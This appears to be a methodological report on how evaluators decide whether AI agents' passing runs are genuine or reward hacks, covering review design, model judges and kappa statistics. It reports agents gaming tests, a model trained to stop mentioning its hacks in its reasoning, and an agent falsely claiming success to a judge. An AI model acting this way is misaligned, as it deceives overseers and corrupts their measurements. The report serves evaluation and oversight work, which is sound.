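The coordinator should also add some runs already known to be clean, for example runs where someone has traced every part of the solution to the agent's own permitted work. Reviewers' verdicts on these runs show how often they disqualify honest work, which is otherwise very hard to measure. Including clean runs also discourages reviewers from assuming that every run is suspect. If reviewers accept 30 out of 30, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on their rate of false disqualification. Adding 30 runs to the 255 passes in the specimen evaluation would mean about 12% more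 reading. The clean runs should involve the same models and kinds of task as the rest so that they don't stand out, and the analyst should leave them out of the score.

### The agent's written reasoning

The agent's written reasoning is evidence about the run, unlike the model's name. In the case where Opus 4 came across later tests in a project's history, its reasoning might show whether its fix relied on them. Written reasoning might also show that an agent knew a step was against the rules, which belongs in the conduct record.

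But the reasoning is the agent's own account, and training can change what the agent mentions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model left 11.2% of its reward hacks out of its reasoning at the start of training and 36.4% by the end.

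Over the same period, hacking-related words in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible during training, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning its hacks.

If the solution features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, while the number the model mentioned in its reasoning fell from about 89 to 80. A reviewer who relied on that reasoning would have concluded that hacking was declining when it was increasing.

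This was one small run and not part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon or show how common the problem is in released models. But outside evaluators usually can't tell whether a model's training put similar pressure on its reasoning, so they should not treat an agent's silence about a shortcut as evidence that it didn't take one. Admissions are still useful, and even at the end of Google's run the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks. Reviewers still have to check an admission against the agent's actions, since an agent may consider a shortcut and then not take it.

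Relying on admissions also makes comparisons between models unfair. Suppose two agents copy the same answer, but their tool calls are ambiguous and only one agent admits the copying in its reasoning. If reviewers treat the admission as decisive, that agent loses its pass and the other may keep it. Their scores would then differ because of how openly they reason, or whether their developers release the reasoning at all.

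Leaving the reasoning out altogether would avoid this, but removing the agent's text makes hacks harder to detect. Belenky and colleagues report that, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, model judges caught 62% of the hacks in Terminal-Wrench when they could read the rewritten messages and 44% when they saw only the actions and their results.

A two-stage ruling keeps most of the benefit. The adjudicator first gets the task, the tool calls and their outputs, and the submitted work, then the scorer's log once the initial description is written. The agent's reasoning and its messages to the user, including any closing summary, are withheld at this stage. Comments in the submitted code remain because they are part of the work. The adjudicator records a ruling that can't later be erased, then reads the agent's text and either confirms the ruling or changes it, citing the passage that prompted the change.

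Showing reviewers the agent's actions before its reasoning matters because a reviewer who has read a persuasive explanation can't put it out of mind. This order also shows how many rulings depend on the agent's own account. It can make reviews slower, though, because a long series of commands is hard to follow without the agent's commentary. Some runs that the reasoning would have explained in a minute may take an hour to reconstruct.

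In the second stage, the adjudicator should change the ruling only if the agent's text leads to something they can confirm elsewhere in the record. For instance, if the reasoning mentions a file that contained the answer, the adjudicator can check whether the agent opened it and whether the submitted work matches the answer. The adjudicator should not uphold a doubtful pass because of an innocent explanation that nothing else supports. An unsupported admission is a good reason to rule the case not settled and seek more evidence, perhaps by scoring the work again without the suspect step.

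When some developers withhold their models' reasoning, the evaluator should compare models using the first-stage rulings, because those are based on the same kinds of evidence for every model. The second-stage rulings can still improve the estimate for any single model whose reasoning is available.

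## Ruling on each run and settling disagreements

When two reviewers record only their verdicts, they can't tell why they disagree. If both work through the same steps and record each one, the coordinator can see whether they noticed different facts in the transcript or applied the rule differently to the same facts.

### From transcript to ruling

A run described by Luo and colleagues shows why the steps are worth separating. GPT-5.5 had to write a program that draws an image at least 99% similar to a target. Its program reached 98.8%. The agent compared its image with the target, found errors along one row of pixels, and added a correction for that row only. The similarity rose to 99.4%, and the run passed.

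The adjudicator starts by recording what the agent did, what information it used and what changed as a result. The record says "the agent added a correction for one row" rather than "the agent faked one row", because "faked" is already a verdict. For each fact, the adjudicator gives the number of the transcript step that supports it. CAISI similarly has its model reviewers return message numbers so that a person checking a flag can go straight to the passage.

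Then the adjudicator applies the rule. This pass depended on the correction, because the image would have failed without it. Whether the correction was within the limits depends on what the task was for. If the agent only had to reproduce this image, comparing it with the target was part of the work. If the task was meant to test whether the agent could work out how the scene was drawn, the correction is output fitted to a test case, which disqualifies the pass. If the task sheet supports both readings, the adjudicator should record "not settled" and give the unclear limit as the reason. Luo and colleagues called the pass unearned and put it in a low-confidence category, for runs with red flags but too little evidence of a violation.

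The last entry is the adjudicator's confidence, preferably as a rough probability that the pass is legitimate. Statisticians could average the probabilities from PARAGON-HF's second panel, which they couldn't have done with phrases like "fairly sure". The numbers will be imprecise, though. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* reports that adjudicators and hospital investigators agreed on 88% of causes of death in one trial, where they chose among three causes. In another trial, they rated on a five-step scale whether the treatment had caused a serious medical problem, and agreed only 54% of the time. Some of that drop comes from having more options, but it is still a reason to record the probability beside the ruling for later analysis and not let it decide the ruling.

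### One reviewer, two, three or a meeting

Extra reviewers help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, 2017) considers assessors who each wrongly report an event in 10% of the patients who had none. If three assessors err independently and the majority decides, the chance that at least two are wrong about the same patient is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If all three always make the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong result stays at 10%.

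Kahan and colleagues also simulated trials of 1,000 patients with assessors who were wrong 20% of the time. Going from one assessor to three raised the chance of detecting a real treatment effect from 40.1% to 55.9% when the correlation between assessors was 0.1, but only from 39.6% to 39.7% when it was 0.9. They cite correlations of 0.50 to 0.83 for specialists judging videos of the bowel, so using more assessors probably helps somewhat in that setting. People reviewing agent runs will tend to make the same mistakes if they all work from the same unclear task sheet, and adding reviewers won't make the sheet clearer.

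The table compares four designs for the 255 passes in the specimen evaluation. The assumptions are half an hour per reading, a 15% disagreement rate between the first two reviewers, and ten minutes of discussion per run in the meeting.

| Design | Reviewers' time | Errors it removes | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 128 hours | Clear mistakes by the scorer | Anything this reviewer misses or judges too harshly or too leniently |
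| Two reviewers, with a third if they disagree | 274 hours | Slips by a single reviewer | Mistakes that two reviewers share |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 383 hours | Slips by a single reviewer | Mistakes that two reviewers share |
| Three reviewers, then a meeting on every run | 510 hours | Slips, and facts that only one reviewer noticed | A dominant member's mistakes, and shared misreadings of the rule |

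Using the third reviewer only for ties gives the same rulings as having all three read everything, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. The full panel costs about 40% more, and its only benefit is to show more clearly which cases were close. Suppose a third of competent reviewers would reject a particular pass. Two reviewers picked at random will agree five times in nine, making the run look uncontroversial, while three will all agree only one time in three. A reasonable compromise is to give every run two reviewers and add a third to the runs that most affect the estimate, whether or not the first two agreed.

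A meeting can correct a ruling that rests on a missed fact. If one reviewer saw the agent open an answer file and the others didn't, showing them that step will probably settle the matter. But a confident or senior member can talk the others into a mistake. Kahan and colleagues point out that a group that follows one member is effectively a single assessor. In their simulations, meetings that left members' error rate unchanged but made their votes more alike did worse than independent voting.

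Voting first and meeting only when there is no majority, as in the specimen charter, is therefore safer. The cited steps also help explain a split vote. Reviewers who cite different steps probably disagree about the facts, and more evidence may help. If they cite the same step and still disagree, they are reading the rule differently, and a vote shows only which reading most of the three prefer. CAISI looks for cases that divide its model reviewers and uses them to find and rewrite unclear rules.

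### The default for doubtful runs

Most procedures have a default ruling for runs where the evidence is inconclusive. Luo and colleagues treat a pass as legitimate unless a judge finds evidence against it. METR re-scores a run as a failure only if the hack is unambiguous and made the attempt look successful. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 13 flagged runs that its reviewers didn't confirm as hacks kept their original scores.

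A default of accepting or rejecting every doubtful run biases the success rate in one direction. Suppose an agent passes 300 of 750 runs, and 250 of those passes are clearly legitimate, 20 are clear hacks and 30 are doubtful. If disqualified runs count as failures, accepting the doubtful passes gives a success rate of 37.3% and rejecting them gives 33.3%. If half of the doubtful passes are legitimate, the correct rate is 35.3%, so each default is off by two percentage points. Reviewers who ruled on the balance of evidence would also make mistakes, but those would partly cancel out.

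Reviewing only the runs that a monitor flags has a similar effect, because every unflagged pass stands. Kahan and colleagues criticise the equivalent practice in trials, where a central panel checks only the events that hospitals report. This practice relies on the hospitals' judgement that no event occurred, yet rechecks their judgement that one did. If a monitor misses 20% of hacks and the adjudicators wrongly clear 5% of the rest, 24% of hacks keep their pass. Honest runs get extra protection, because they lose their pass only if the monitor and the adjudicators are both wrong.

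The better default for doubtful passes depends on which mistake would do more harm. If the worry is overstated capability, as when a company is choosing an agent or a developer is claiming progress, the evaluator should reject doubtful passes. A developer can usually rerun a doubtful task with the loophole closed. But an evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous capability should accept doubtful passes. If the model still stays below the danger threshold, the conclusion doesn't depend on those rulings. METR went further with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and counted even the confirmed hacks as successes, to check that its penalties weren't making the model look safer than it was.

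Either default could be called "conservative", so the label doesn't help in choosing between them. Luo and colleagues call their approach conservative and cite evidence that model judges without a reference answer give too much credit. Presuming that passes are legitimate doesn't correct that, although having a second judge challenge the verdict might. The presumption does reduce false accusations, which is a good reason to use it in a study of how often models cheat. Luo and colleagues partly reverse it with their low-confidence category, which counts a pass as unearned if it has red flags but too little evidence of a violation.

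Under the legitimacy rule proposed earlier, the adjudicator marks doubtful runs "not settled". An analyst can then count those runs as legitimate or as hacks, depending on the question, or try both, so people with opposite worries can use the same rulings.

### How two studies used model judges

Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used model judges on 3,810 passing runs. Before a model read a run, a fixed program scanned it for signs that the agent had inspected the project's history, contacted outside websites or touched files that the scorer relies on. If the agent had looked at the history, the program also compared what the agent saw with what it submitted. Every run went to a judge, flagged or not, and the flags only guided the judging.

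The primary judge reads the transcript, the flags, the scorer's output and the submission, then labels the pass legitimate, unearned or a violation. A second judge then argues the other side, looking for violations in passes the primary judge accepted and checking the evidence against those it rejected. When the two judges disagree, a different model makes the final decision.

Disagreements changed 7.9% of cases. Luo and colleagues describe that as uncommon, but rejections were uncommon too. Counting each model's tasks separately, the agents passed 3,391 tasks, and the judges found an unearned pass or a violation on 313 of them, about 9%. The two percentages may not measure quite the same things, but they suggest that second opinions mattered a great deal for runs in real doubt. As a check, two of the researchers labelled 39 runs themselves. They agreed on 31, and the pipeline matched all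 31 of those labels. The other eight were a harder test, but without an agreed label, the researchers couldn't check the pipeline on them.

In *BAITBENCH*, the judges had something closer to an answer key, because the shortcuts were planted. Agents built models to predict values in tables of synthetic data, and each of the three tasks had a shortcut that raised the score on a visible test set but not on a hidden one. In two tasks, the training data contained examples closely related to those in the visible test set, so an agent could look up answers instead of predicting them. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so no legitimate method could reliably beat 50%.

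Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each judged 1,258 runs by seven agents. Both judges saw the agent's code, its file access, its written summary and its scores on both test sets. They agreed on 93.6% of the runs. GLM-5.2, which doesn't belong to any of the agents' model families, then judged every run again. It put the hacking rate at 59.5%, compared with an average of 57.1% for the original judges.

This close agreement depended partly on the hidden scores. The instructions told the judges to call a run a hack if its solution showed the expected gap between the visible and hidden scores, and most agent evaluations can't provide evidence that clear. The judges agreed less when the gap was harder to interpret. Of their 81 disagreements, 57 were on the coin-flip task, mainly because the judges made different allowances for luck.

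### How far to trust model judges

The best argument for model judges is the time they save. If two people each read all 1,258 of those runs, at half an hour per run, they would need 1,258 hours in total. Models also don't get tired, but they are less consistent than one might expect. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, gave a judge three identical copies of the same work and got scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175. In another test, the software feeding a judge had left out the charts in a financial memo. The judge marked the chart items correct while noting that it couldn't verify them. Running a judge several times reveals random variation but doesn't supply missing evidence.

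A consistent judge can still favour some agents over others. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had models judge code changes that tests had already marked as working or failing. On the same tasks, the judges wrongly accepted failed changes more often when a more capable agent had written them. On a customer-service benchmark, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a habit that the official scoring ignored.

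A judge checked on one model's runs may be less accurate on the next model's. When Li used error rates from old versions of coding agents to correct the scores of new ones, the error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. However, Li's judges were assessing whether the work was correct, not whether the agent had hacked the test.

Agreement between two model judges is weak evidence on a hard case, even if the judges come from different developers, because they can still share mistakes. For *BAITBENCH*, people labelled 31 runs, mostly difficult ones, without seeing the judges' verdicts. In 23 of these runs, the two judges agreed and the person gave a clear verdict. The person contradicted both judges in five of the 23. The people may have been wrong in some of those five, and the judges would presumably do better on easier runs.

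The same study found little sign that judges favour agents from their own model family. Relative to the gap between the two judges on other developers' agents, Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.8 percentage points more lenient towards Claude agents, and GPT-5.4 was 2.5 points more lenient towards the GPT agent. Neither result is statistically significant, though the interval for GPT-5.4 only just includes zero. The hidden scores also left little room for favouritism, which could be stronger on runs with less clear evidence, so adding a judge from an unrelated developer is an easy precaution.

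Model judges may also accept what the agent says about its own work. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a study of judges on web tasks, describes an agent that repeatedly failed to apply a filter and then said it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that judges wrongly passed more failed web tasks when only the agent's stated reasoning was changed, and that warning the judges reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. But when Li randomly varied whether judges of code saw the agent's final message, seeing it made no difference on average to how often they accepted failed work. Perhaps a claim about code is easier to check against the code itself. Withholding the agent's text until after a first ruling, as proposed earlier for people, should also help model judges.

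Model judges seem good enough for runs with plain evidence, such as a downloaded solution that the agent submitted unchanged. People should still rule when the judges disagree or report doubt, when the verdict depends on what the task was meant to measure, or when the agent did something the rule doesn't cover. They should also review the passes that most affect the estimate and a random sample of the runs on which the judges agree. Li's results suggest drawing a new sample for each new model. In a study the size of *BAITBENCH*, two people could each read the 81 disputed runs and 100 others in a combined 181 hours, about a seventh of the time needed to read every run. CAISI recommends storing such human labels so that evaluators can reuse them to validate automatic reviewers.

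### Keeping the contested label

Recording only a final verdict for each run hides whether the judges disagreed. In one run that Luo and colleagues describe, Opus 4.5 noticed that its instructions asked for new behaviour but an existing test expected the old. It followed the instructions and disclosed that the test still failed. The primary judge called the pass unearned because the agent hadn't resolved the conflict, while the second judge called it legitimate. The final label was "unearned". Luo and colleagues disclose the split, but a reader who saw only the final label couldn't distinguish this run from one that both judges called unearned.

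The coordinator should therefore mark a run as contested if the ruling was "not settled" or if the reviewers' first votes differed, even if a majority then decided it. The coordinator should also record the votes, the probabilities and the reason for the doubt with the label. The majority's ruling still stands, so the evaluator can compute a headline score as usual.

Suppose two evaluators each disqualify 20 of an agent's 300 passes. The first evaluator's panel was unanimous on all 20, while the second's split two to one on 15. The scores are identical, but a different panel could easily have restored many of those 15 passes. If the second evaluator keeps only the verdicts, nobody can later find out that those votes were close. Similarly, METR confirmed 14 of 27 flagged runs, but a reader can't tell from those counts how many of the other 13 were close calls.

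Keeping the disagreements can also make a result more convincing. *BAITBENCH* recalculated its hacking rate using only the runs on which both judges agreed, and the rate rose from 57.1% to 57.9%, so the disputed runs barely affected it.

Requiring a reason may not stop reviewers from overusing "not settled", so the coordinator should also compare how often each of them uses it. If runs are assigned at random and one reviewer leaves 20% unsettled while the others leave 5%, that reviewer probably needs more training.

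But restricting the "unclear" option too tightly can keep judges from reporting that the evidence is complete but the rule is vague. *BAITBENCH* let its judges answer "unclear" only when the evidence was contradictory or critically incomplete. On the coin-flip task, the rule didn't specify how far above 50% a score had to be to count as a hack. Claude Opus 4.6 put the hacking rate at 11.7%, and GPT-5.4 put it at 21.0%.

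## Measuring agreement between reviewers with kappa

Keeping every reviewer's first vote lets an analyst measure how much the rulings depend on who made them. The simplest measure is the percentage of runs on which two reviewers agree, but it can be high even if neither examines the runs. Two reviewers who each accept a random 95% of passes will agree on about 90% of them, nearly always by accepting. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce.

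### From a two-by-two table to kappa

Suppose two reviewers rule on the same N passes, and each reviewer either disqualifies or accepts every pass. Four counts describe the outcome.

| | Second reviewer disqualifies | Second reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer disqualifies | a | b | a + b |
| First reviewer accepts | c | d | c + d |
| Total | a + c | b + d | N |

The observed agreement, Po, is (a + d)/N. The expected agreement, Pe, is how often the reviewers would agree if each disqualified the same number of passes but picked them at random. They would then both disqualify a pass with probability (a + b)(a + c)/N² and both accept it with probability (c + d)(b + d)/N². Pe is the sum of the two, and

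kappa = (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe).

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the largest value the numerator could take. Kappa is 1 if the reviewers always agree, 0 if they agree as often as would be expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

### Scale AI's 39 runs

To check their model judges, two of the Scale AI researchers labelled each of 39 runs as legitimate, unearned, or a violation. Luo and colleagues report that when violations are counted as unearned, the two annotators agreed on 34 runs (87.2%), yet kappa was only 0.25.

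The paper doesn't print the table behind these figures, but only two tables fit them, and they are mirror images of each other. The same annotator was harsher in all five disagreements, so one disagreement cell holds five runs and the other is empty. The 34 agreements must split into 33 and 1, because 32 and 2 would give a kappa of 0.40, and 34 and 0 would give a kappa of 0.

Those figures don't reveal whether the common label was "legitimate" or "unearned", but the three-label result does. With all three labels, the annotators agreed on only 31 runs. In the other three, they must have agreed that the pass was unearned but disagreed about whether it was a violation. At least three runs were therefore unearned in both annotators' view, so the cell with 33 runs is the unearned one. The reconstructed table is:

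| | Milder annotator: unearned | Milder annotator: legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsher annotator: unearned | 33 | 5 | 38 |
| Harsher annotator: legitimate | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 33 | 6 | 39 |

The expected agreement is (38 × 33 + 1 × 6)/39², or 82.8%. The annotators' actual agreement was 4.3 percentage points higher, out of a possible 17.2, which gives a kappa of 0.25.

The reconstruction also weakens the study's most reassuring result, that the model judges matched all 31 labels on which the annotators fully agreed. Only one of those 31 runs was legitimate, so the match is decent evidence that the judges recognise unearned passes, but almost none about how often they would disqualify legitimate ones. The sample also differed greatly from the passes in the main study, where the judges found fault on only about 9% of the tasks that agents passed.

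### Why kappa falls when one label is rare

If the two annotators' 34 agreements had been 17 unearned and 17 legitimate, and their five disagreements had stayed the same, expected agreement would have been 49%. Kappa would have been 0.75, three times its actual value, even though the annotators would have disagreed just as often.

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this paradox in 1990. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives examples with 100 cases each. Two raters who agree on 85 cases have a kappa of 0.70 if both labels are about equally common, but 0.32 if one label makes up nearly 90% of the ratings. In another example, the raters agree on 90 cases but kappa is −0.05, because they never agree on the rare label. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that the effect becomes noticeable once one label covers more than about 60%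 of cases. Most agent evaluations are well above that level, since reviewers usually accept the great majority of passes.

Adding labels can raise kappa even when reviewers agree less often. Luo and colleagues' annotators agreed 87.2% of the time with two labels and 79.5% with three, but kappa rose from 0.25 to 0.54. It rose because splitting the unearned passes into two groups cut the agreement expected by chance from 83% to about 55%.

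A low kappa can be an accurate result rather than a paradox. If reviewers agree on only one legitimate pass, there is little evidence that they can tell legitimate passes from the others. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their limits, compared a Gemini 3 Flash judge with human annotators. Kappa was 0.85 for one kind of violation, involving reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two kinds that were rare in some of the tasks. The study attributes the low values to this rarity, which is plausible, but a judge that missed every real violation and raised a few false alarms would also have a kappa just below zero. Readers need the four counts to tell which explanation is right.

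### Other statistics for the same table

Statisticians have proposed several replacements for kappa. The table shows their values for Luo and colleagues' 39 runs and for the imaginary reviewers who each accept a random 95% of passes.

| Statistic | Luo and colleagues' annotators | Reviewers who accept 95% at random |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Kappa | 0.25 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0.74 | 0.81 |
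| Gwet's AC1 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Agreement on the common label | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Agreement on the rare label | 0.29 | 0.05 |

With two labels, prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets the expected agreement at 50%, as if reviewers who guessed would use both labels equally often. It equals 2Po − 1, where Po is the proportion of cases on which the reviewers agree, so it rescales the percentage agreement without adding information.

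Kilem Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different expected agreement, 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of cases that the two reviewers put under one label. Gwet assumes that reviewers guess only on some cases, and that lopsided labels are a sign that they rarely guessed. In Scale AI's table q is 71/78, which makes the expected agreement 16% and AC1 0.85. The assumption is reasonable for careful reviewers who seldom meet a hack, but it fails badly for careless ones. In the table, both AC1 and PABAK are higher for the reviewers who read nothing than for the annotators who did the work.

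Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala devised. It divides the sum of the squared agreement counts by the sum of the products of the matching row and column totals. The B-statistic is 0.87 for Scale AI's table and 0.90 for the random reviewers, so it has the same weakness.

Agreement on each label is the most useful addition to kappa. It is twice the number of runs that both reviewers gave the label, divided by the number of times the two reviewers used it in total. In Scale AI's table, this is 2 × 1/(1 + 6), or 0.29, for "legitimate" and 66/71, or 0.93, for "unearned". A single summary figure can't show that agreement is low on one label and high on the other. However, these figures aren't corrected for chance, so agreement on a very common label will nearly always look good.

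None of these figures is adequate alone, so the evaluator should publish the two-by-two table, whose four numbers let readers calculate whichever statistic they prefer. Kappa and the agreement on each label can go beside it.

### Intervals and verbal labels

A kappa from 39 runs is very imprecise. For Scale AI's study, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.15 to 0.66, and a cruder but also common formula gives −0.36 to 0.86. Neither formula is reliable when one cell of the agreement table holds a single run and another is empty, but the interval should be wide. Kappa would have been 0.46 if the harsher annotator had accepted one more of the passes that the milder one accepted, and 0 if the harsher annotator had accepted none of them.

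Many studies translate kappa into words using a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary. On this scale, the confidence interval for the Scale AI study runs from "poor" to "substantial".

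The labels also encourage people to choose whichever statistic gives the better label. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* describes diagnoses of personality disorder for which agreement was "moderate" by kappa (0.565) and "substantial" by AC1 (0.757). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the scale behind these labels isn't appropriate for AC1.

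The textbook page *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* recommends the better standard of setting the required kappa according to the decision being made, which applies strongly to agents. A kappa of 0.6 may be fine if two models are 20 points apart but far too low if they are one point apart.

### More than two reviewers or two rulings

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious. That doesn't suit the three rulings in the specimen charter, because the disagreement is smaller when one reviewer chooses "not settled" and another disqualifies the pass than when one accepts it and another disqualifies it. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when rulings are close. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses weighted kappa for scores on a three-point scale and ordinary kappa for yes-or-no judgements, which is sensible.

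Suppose two reviewers each accept 60 of 100 passes, disqualify 20 and leave 20 unsettled, and they give the same ruling on 80. Ordinary kappa is 0.64 regardless of which rulings they disagree between on the other 20. If "not settled" counts as halfway between the other two rulings, weighted kappa is 0.75 when every disagreement is between "legitimate" and "not settled", and 0.50 when every one is between "legitimate" and "disqualified". Because the choice of weights affects the result, the charter should specify them in advance.

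Cohen's kappa also requires the same two reviewers throughout. Under the specimen charter, the coordinator picks two of three adjudicators at random for each run, so Fleiss' kappa is a better fit. It works with any number of rulings per run, as long as the number is the same for every run, and the reviewers can differ between runs. It calculates expected agreement from how often the whole group uses each label. The analyst should leave out the third adjudicator's tie-breaking votes, since only disputed runs have them.

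Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible if some runs have more rulings than others, or if reviewers give numbers, such as the probability that a pass is legitimate. All three statistics still depend on how common each label is. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* therefore advises checking the value for each category.

Kappa for a group of reviewers can be noticeably higher than kappa for one pair within it. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), three models labelled the actions in agents' transcripts. On one set of transcripts, Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.76, but the kappas for the pairs were 0.85, 0.74 and 0.69. Gwet shows in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that a formula built into widely used software isn't valid for calculating a confidence interval for Fleiss' kappa. The analyst can instead resample the tasks at random many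 times, keeping each task's runs together, and see how much kappa varies. Resampling individual runs would make the interval too narrow, because one unclear task can cause disagreement on all of its runs.

### Recent values

In *BAITBENCH*, kappa between the two original model judges was 0.87 overall, but it ranged from 0.74 for runs by Gemini 3 Flash to 0.96 for runs by GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 classed 109 of Gemini 3 Flash's 180 runs as hacks and the GPT-5.4 judge classed 126, a gap of more than nine percentage points. On GPT-5.4's own 180 runs, the two judges' counts were 88 and 92. An evaluator who reported only the overall kappa would hide how much more Gemini 3 Flash's result depended on the choice of judge.

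*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) compares model judges with a human annotator. The runs were already known to be hacks, and the judges had to decide whether the agent's written reasoning acknowledged the hack, hid it or presented it as legitimate. The annotator labelled 150 randomly chosen runs without seeing the models' answers.

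| Who labelled the runs | What they labelled | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (*BAITBENCH*, all tasks) | Whether the run was a hack | 93.6% | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (*BAITBENCH*, coin-flip task) | Whether the run was a hack | 86.4% | 0.52 |
| A person and Claude Opus 4.8 (Hu and colleagues) | How the reasoning treated a known hack | 93.3% | 0.83 |
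| A person and Gemini 3.1 Pro (Hu and colleagues) | How the reasoning treated a known hack | 89.3% | 0.74 |
| A person and GPT-5.5 (Hu and colleagues) | How the reasoning treated a known hack | 87.3% | 0.70 |
| Two people (Luo and colleagues) | Whether the pass was unearned | 87.2% | 0.25 |

The last two rows have almost the same percentage agreement but very different kappas, mainly because the rarer labels were more common in Hu and colleagues' sample. The difference in kappa therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is a better judge than Luo and colleagues' annotators.

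Kappa on the coin-flip task was only 0.52, partly because the judges disagreed more than on the other two tasks and partly because hacks were rare. If each judge had classed half the runs as hacks, the same 86.4% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.73. The gap between 0.73 and the other tasks' kappas of 0.89 and 0.94 is due to the greater disagreement, and the further drop to 0.52 is due to the rarity of hacks.

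### Agreement between models and shared error

High agreement between models may only mean that they share mistakes, as the hard cases in *BAITBENCH* suggested. In Hu and colleagues' study, the three models agreed with one another on 93% to 97% of 491 runs, but two of them agreed with the person on less than 90% of the 150 runs that the person also reviewed. All three models found the reasoning deceptive more often than the person did, in 30% to 35% of the 491 runs compared with 24% of the 150. The gap for GPT-5.5 is too large to be explained by which runs happened to be in the smaller sample.

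The models may still be right, because Hu and colleagues had only one human annotator, who may have been too lenient. They chose Claude Opus 4.8 as their main judge because it agreed best with that annotator. That is reasonable, but it may have selected the model that shared the annotator's blind spots.

Agreement between a model and itself is even weaker evidence. *TraceML* (2026), which labels the purpose of each change in machine-learning projects, reports a kappa of 0.83 between repeated runs of one model. Between two different models, kappa was 0.61, or 0.72 excluding unparseable outputs. A human check of the published labels gave 0.68. An evaluator who only ran one judge twice would have been overconfident in the labels.

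To find shared errors, evaluators need evidence that doesn't come from another judge of the same kind. Hu and colleagues had such evidence for the runs they labeled as hacks. They counted a run as a hack only if its code contained a known trick, passed a weak scorer and failed a stricter one that the trick couldn't fool. They then inspected 400 of these hacks by hand and confirmed them all. The inspection could reveal false accusations but not missed hacks. The coordinator can test for both kinds of mistake by adding known hacks to the known clean runs already mixed into each batch.

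### A bad rule or a harsher reviewer

Even perfect agreement between reviewers doesn't show that their rule is right. Suppose a charter disqualified every run in which the agent searched the project's history. Anyone can check whether a search happened, so kappa would be close to 1, but the rule would also disqualify runs in which the agent searched for an honest reason. A vaguer rule that disqualified only runs where the pass depended on what the agent found would produce a lower kappa and probably better rulings. Evaluators who treat kappa as a target will be tempted to choose the first rule.

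Kappa also doesn't show which reviewer is stricter. All five of the Scale AI annotators' disagreements with two labels went the same way, as did all eight with three labels. If the annotators had been equally strict, the chance of all eight going the same way would have been 1 in 128. With two labels, one annotator accepted one pass and the other accepted six, so they could have agreed on at most 34 runs and reached a kappa of at most 0.25. They seem to have disagreed only about how strict to be.

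A difference in strictness can even raise kappa. In two of Shankar and Bangdiwala's examples, the raters agree on 60 of 100 cases. Kappa is 0.13 when one rater says yes to 60 cases and the other to 70, but 0.26 when one says yes to 30 and the other to 60. This is a good reason to publish each reviewer's disqualification rate and the number of disagreements in each direction. *BAITBENCH*'s judges also differed in strictness. On the coin-flip task, GPT-5.4 reported a hack in 47 runs where Claude Opus 4.6 did not, and the reverse happened in eight.

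### Drawing the sample

An agreement study should use the reviewers' first votes, because discussion makes later ones more alike. Under the specimen charter, reviewers already cast these votes on all 150 flagged passes and on 105 of the 1,050 unflagged ones. Reviewing every flagged pass gives the study enough suspected hacks to be informative, but it also makes them a far larger share of the sample than of the evaluation.

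Suppose the first two adjudicators both disqualify 66 passes, all of them flagged, and disagree on 34 flagged passes and four unflagged ones, with each adjudicator disqualifying half of the disputed passes in each group. If the analyst weights all 255 sampled passes equally, agreement is 85% and kappa is 0.66. But each unflagged pass in the sample represents ten in the evaluation. Counting each of them ten times raises agreement to 94% and lowers kappa to 0.61. Agreement on the "disqualified" label falls from 0.78 to 0.64, because the four disagreements among unflagged passes now count as 40.

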